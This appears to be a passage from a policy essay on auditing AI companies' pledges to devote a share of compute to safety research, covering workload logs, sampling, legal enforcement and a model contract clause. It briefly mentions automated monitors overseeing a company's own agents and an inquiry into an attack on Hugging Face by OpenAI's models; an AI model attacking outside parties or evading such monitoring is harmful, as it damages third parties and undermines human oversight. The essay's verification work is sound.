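The auditors who found mislabelled nanotechnology projects had a legal right to see the agencies' files. Outsiders checking a private pledge have no such right unless the company grants it. The most detailed plan for granting it is Dean and Larsen's "verified compute allocation disclosures", published on November 17, 2026. They designed it to enforce a limit on capability work, but most of it would also suit a pledge to do safety research.

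### From the log to the published figure

The company's engineers would first build a database with an entry for every workload, or job, that its chips run. In the sample log, one engineer's training job takes 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. The entry for a research job links to any AI agents the job started and to any agent that started it. Because agents now launch jobs themselves, an auditor without these links might not be able to tell whose project a job belonged to. Entries for monitoring link to the work being monitored.

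Engineers then convert the hours on different chips to one unit. Suppose the safety teams at Larkfield, the invented company, use 10 million hours on old chips, while everyone else uses 90 million hours on new chips that do 2.5 times as much work per hour. The safety teams then have 10 percent of the raw hours but only 4.3 percent of the computing. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios so that outsiders can redo this calculation.

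AI systems and people would need to share the work of classifying compute jobs, because people can check only a few. At Anthropic, for example, automated monitors overseeing the company's own agents flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those go to a person, according to IT之家. The classification would also need written rules for borderline research.

The company also has to estimate how much of its compute is idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. The log is least helpful here, because an idle chip has no job to record. Electrical measurements could help. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the current flowing into a chip and trained a detector on the patterns of idling and of serving users. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the intervals in which the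 chip was training a model, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, detectors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a data centre would need a way to combine the signals. The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work, and it can't distinguish safety research from capability research, since both involve training models.

About every two weeks, the company would publish the allocation, its methods, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 research projects that it had classed as not advancing capabilities, drawn at random so that a project with twice the compute was twice as likely to appear.

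Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. The auditor would need access to the log and to the code behind sampled jobs, and a count of the company's chips from someone else's records, such as a cloud provider's bills. Lifland would like governments to support the auditors, and considers verification essential and publication desirable. Publication matters more for a voluntary pledge, because embarrassment may be the only penalty for breaking it.

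Opinions differ on how much of this is possible now. For compute, the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists "amount and allocation" among the things outsiders can verify today or in the near future. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools aren't ready. But that survey is about treaties between countries that expect each other to cheat. An auditor invited by a company can read the log and question the staff, so the company doesn't have to wait for those tools before making a pledge.

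### How precise the figure can be

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to get around it. They argue that further auditing measures could keep error to "~6%" even under that pressure. In their summary of the argument, they don't specify what the figure is a percentage of, but it probably means 6 percent of all compute, since they express every share in their sample disclosure that way.

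On that reading, the error is larger than the 4 percent of compute that goes to non-capability research in the specimen, so the true figure could be anything from zero to 10 percent. The error would also be about twice Anthropic's safety share for July. EconoTimes reported that share as 6 percent of research compute, which is perhaps 3 percent of all compute. If Dean and Larsen instead mean 6 percent of each category's own hours, the true figure behind a reported 4 percent would be between about 3.8 and 4.2 percent, which is precise enough for any pledge. A contract that uses their figure needs to specify which meaning applies.

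An error of six percentage points is tolerable for Dean and Larsen's purpose. If a company says it has cut capability research from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent, and the true figure is 26 percent, it has still made a very large cut. The share promised in a safety pledge is much smaller, so the same error would matter more.

However, the same number of misreported hours can do very different amounts of damage to a safety pledge. Work can be misclassified or left out of the log. Suppose Larkfield reports 10 million hours of safety research out of 100 million in total, but has misreported 6 million hours of capability research:

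| How Larkfield treated the 6 million hours | Reported safety share | True safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as safety research | 10 percent | 4 percent |
| Counted them as serving customers | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Left them out of the log | 10 percent | 9.4 percent |

All three errors are equally serious for a limit on capability research, but only the first matters much for a safety pledge measured against all compute. The auditor of such a pledge can therefore concentrate on the hours that the company calls safety research, which are a small part of the total.

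The random sample of projects is a good way to detect mislabelled safety hours. If a tenth of the hours are mislabelled, a sample of 30 projects has a 96 percent chance of including at least one bad project. If all 30 are sound, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that less than about 10 percent of the safety hours are mislabelled. At Larkfield that is 1 million hours, or one percentage point of all compute. With 120 sound projects, the limit falls to about a quarter of a point. These figures assume that the auditor draws the sample and judges every project correctly. To judge a project correctly, the auditor needs to see its code and results as well as the company's one-paragraph description.

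Sampling can't settle honest disagreements about research that improves both safety and capability. Besides its plan to make companies publish the code and results, the AI Futures Project suggests having auditors estimate how much a company would gain by using its safety research in its leading models. The government would then adjust the required share to allow for those gains. This is sensible for a regulator, but the estimates would be too uncertain to show whether a company had broken a promise.

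### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would embed independent evaluators from several organisations and give them access to systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as how compute is allocated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has since started working with embedded evaluators.

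That doesn't mean anyone has checked the 6 percent figure. An evaluator who spends the first months on security or on the behaviour of a new model may not get to the compute records for some time. Anthropic could settle this by asking its evaluators to repeat the July calculation and publish the result.

Amodei has given a good reason for outsiders to do this. Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but, as he wrote in an earlier essay, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An embedded evaluator helps with this only if the evaluator, not the company, decides what to publish. METR's October assessment of Anthropic only partly met that condition, because most of its best evidence was redacted.

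### Making a false or broken pledge costly

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their figures through a channel that punishes false reports. Even if nobody ever brought a case, they expect that executives and directors would check the numbers more carefully before signing them. In the United States there are five main possibilities:

| Route | Who could act | What they would have to prove |
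|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | The company put the pledge in its published safety framework and didn't comply, or made a materially false statement about complying |
| Securities law | Investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The company made a false statement that a reasonable investor would consider important; often also intent or recklessness |
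| Consumer-protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state | The claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and to affect their choices |
| Contract | The other party | The agreement was binding and the company broke it; for damages, also a loss |
| A legal minimum share | The regulator | The law covered the company and its share was too low |

SB 53, a California law of 2025, applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that a company meant to break its framework, though a false statement is excused if the company made it reasonably and in good faith. The law's weakness is its penalty of at most $1 million per violation. If Larkfield promised 10 percent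 of its 100 million hours, the promise would be worth $20 million a year at $2 an hour. A single fine might then cost Larkfield a twentieth of what it saved by doing nothing. A company can also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Dean and Larsen recommend SB 53 only as a starting point.

Securities law has stronger penalties, but it is better suited to punishing false statements than broken promises. If a registration statement for a share sale contains a materially false figure, investors who bought those shares can sue without proving that the company intended to deceive them. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company began presenting its proposed share sale to investors on November 10, 2026, so any percentage for safety stated in that sale's registration statement would be subject to this rule. For most other public statements,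 investors must prove intent or recklessness, and show that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The SEC doesn't have to show a loss. A broken promise counts as a false statement only if the company didn't mean it at the time, or hid facts that made it misleading.

Investors may also have trouble showing a loss, because a company that skimps on safety research saves money and its share price may not fall. Vague claims are almost impossible to challenge. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing people about the risks of AI. This may well be true, but "a substantial fraction" is too vague for anyone to prove the claim false.

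The FTC doesn't need to prove intent or show that a customer lost money. It presumes that explicit claims matter to customers, though Larkfield could reply that nobody chooses a chatbot based on the developer's safety share. A first case usually ends in an order about future conduct, with large fines only if the company violates the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 privacy order.

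A public announcement is not usually a contract, so members of the public can't sue to enforce it. Larkfield could solve this by signing an agreement with a university or nonprofit that would receive any missing hours. The recipient would have a reason to sue, and the loss would be easy to calculate. The amount owed should be close to the shortfall, because American courts can refuse to enforce a sum that punishes the company instead of compensating the other party.

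A legal minimum would be the easiest to enforce, since the regulator wouldn't have to prove that a company had made a promise or a false statement, or that anyone had suffered a loss. The AI Futures Project suggests that if penalties were harsh enough, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify how companies used their compute. But legislators would have to pass the law first. Amodei's outline for federal legislation in November would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supports all three, but none of the outline's five principles is a minimum share for safety.

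A company could also use a legal minimum as an excuse, claiming that meeting it was enough. Amodei argues that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through lack of reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but thinks liability alone is not enough.

A contract is the best way to enforce a pledge that a company makes today. If the company also published the pledge in its SB 53 framework and the yearly figure in its securities filings, it would face penalties for lying about them.

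### Cost, secrecy and privacy

Audits of AI companies can be expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models used $400,000 in tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. That is 2 percent of the $20 million that Larkfield's safety compute would be worth, although it leaves out the investigators' pay. Checking a log for a whole year might cost several times as much and still be a small part of the pledge.

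The more serious worry is who pays for an inquiry, since OpenAI provided the credits for METR's. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors under the White House accord. The question is fair, though Desai's own firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules. California's legislature has passed SB 813, a bill under which the state would certify independent verifiers by 2028. Until then, a company could pay into a fund and let someone else choose the auditor.

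Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a bigger problem for judging whether a model is safe than for counting GPU-hours, since a GPU-hour stays the same when models improve. But it also makes research harder to classify, because new kinds will appear that the pledge's list doesn't mention.

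Companies will also object that a list of research projects reveals trade secrets. The auditor can review the details under a confidentiality agreement and publish only totals and short descriptions. Technical methods might eventually reduce the need for trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a sealed computing environment that would produce a report in an agreed format and reveal nothing else. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a company's models or machines. Some secrecy would remain, and readers would have to take the auditor's word for whatever they can't see.

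Customers' privacy is easier to protect under a safety pledge measured against all compute than under a limit on capability research, because an auditor of the pledge needs only the number of compute hours. Dean and Larsen's log leaves out the text of conversations when the company has agreed with a customer not to keep it, but an auditor of the limit might still need to know what those customers were doing.

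Even with a perfect audit, a company gets credit for what it spends rather than what the research achieves, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Hours could count only once the company has written up the work, much as Hong Kong pays only for completed safety tasks. That would exclude abandoned projects but not unimportant ones. Someone therefore needs to assess the research as well as the percentage, and a pledge can't replace a decision about whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

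### A model clause

The following is a commitment to 10 percent for Larkfield. "The Institute" is an outside research body that has signed the agreement. A lawyer would add definitions and annexes.

1. **Resource.** Larkfield will measure compute in H100-equivalent GPU-hours. It will publish the conversion ratio for each type of chip before first using it and will not change the ratio afterwards.
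2. **What counts.** Only research listed in Annex A counts: alignment, interpretability, methods for controlling AI systems, and tests for which Larkfield has stated in advance which results would delay a release. Larkfield must also have written up the work for the auditor. Research that significantly improves capabilities does not count, and neither does running safeguards. Larkfield will report the hours for each of these separately.
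3. **Base.** The base is all compute over which Larkfield or its affiliates have operational control, including idle chips.
4. **Share.** Larkfield will use at least 10 percent of the base for safety research, and never fewer hours than the clause required in the year before.
5. **Period.** The commitment applies separately to each calendar year from 2027 to 2030. At the end of each quarter, the share for the year to date must be at least 8 percent. Larkfield may not weaken these terms for a year that has begun.
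6. **Check and remedy.** The Institute will choose an auditor that does no other business with Larkfield. The auditor will have access to the workload log, the code and the chip suppliers' bills. Each quarter it will examine 30 safety projects, drawn at random in proportion to compute, and deduct the proportion that fails to qualify. By March 31 it will publish the share, the total hours and the margin of error. If that margin exceeds one percentage point, the lower end of the range will decide whether Larkfield has complied. Larkfield will give any missing hours to safety researchers chosen by the Institute, for use within six months, and will start no large training run (as Annex B defines it) until it has made them available. These hours will not count towards a later year. The Institute may enforce this clause in court.

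The test of operational control comes from how Epoch AI treats models that run on other companies' clouds. Because the base includes idle chips, nobody has to prove which chips were idle. The quarterly minimum keeps Larkfield from postponing the research until December but still allows a large training run early in the year.

Suppose Larkfield has 100 million hours in 2027 and reports 10.6 million for safety. If the auditor rejects 6 of the 120 projects it examines, it deducts 5 percent. That leaves 10.07 million, so Larkfield has kept its commitment. If the auditor rejects 12, the total falls to 9.54 million, and Larkfield owes outside researchers 460,000 hours, worth about $920,000. Larkfield can afford that, so the halt on training matters more than the cost of the hours.

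### A checklist after one year

A reader with the auditor's figures can judge the commitment as follows:

- Recalculate the share from the published hours, using the definitions and conversion ratios in force on January 1.
- Compare the total with outside evidence, such as cloud contracts, company filings and data centre capacity. A large gap may mean that the log is incomplete.
- See whether safety hours rose while dual-use or safeguard hours fell by a similar amount. If so, ask for the names of the projects that moved.
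- Find out how many sampled projects the auditor rejected and why, and whether the auditor saw code or only descriptions.
- Check each quarter's share, not only the year's.
- Ask who chose and paid the auditor, what Larkfield redacted, and whether the auditor agreed to the redactions.
- Ask the safety teams, under whistleblower protection, how much compute they requested and how much they received.
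- Read a few of the write-ups, and look for a decision about a model that the research changed.
- If there was a shortfall, confirm with the outside researchers that they received usable hours, and with the auditor that no large training run started first.
- Record the result as kept, broken or unverified. If the auditor could not see the log or the chip count, the result is unverified, whatever percentage Larkfield announced.
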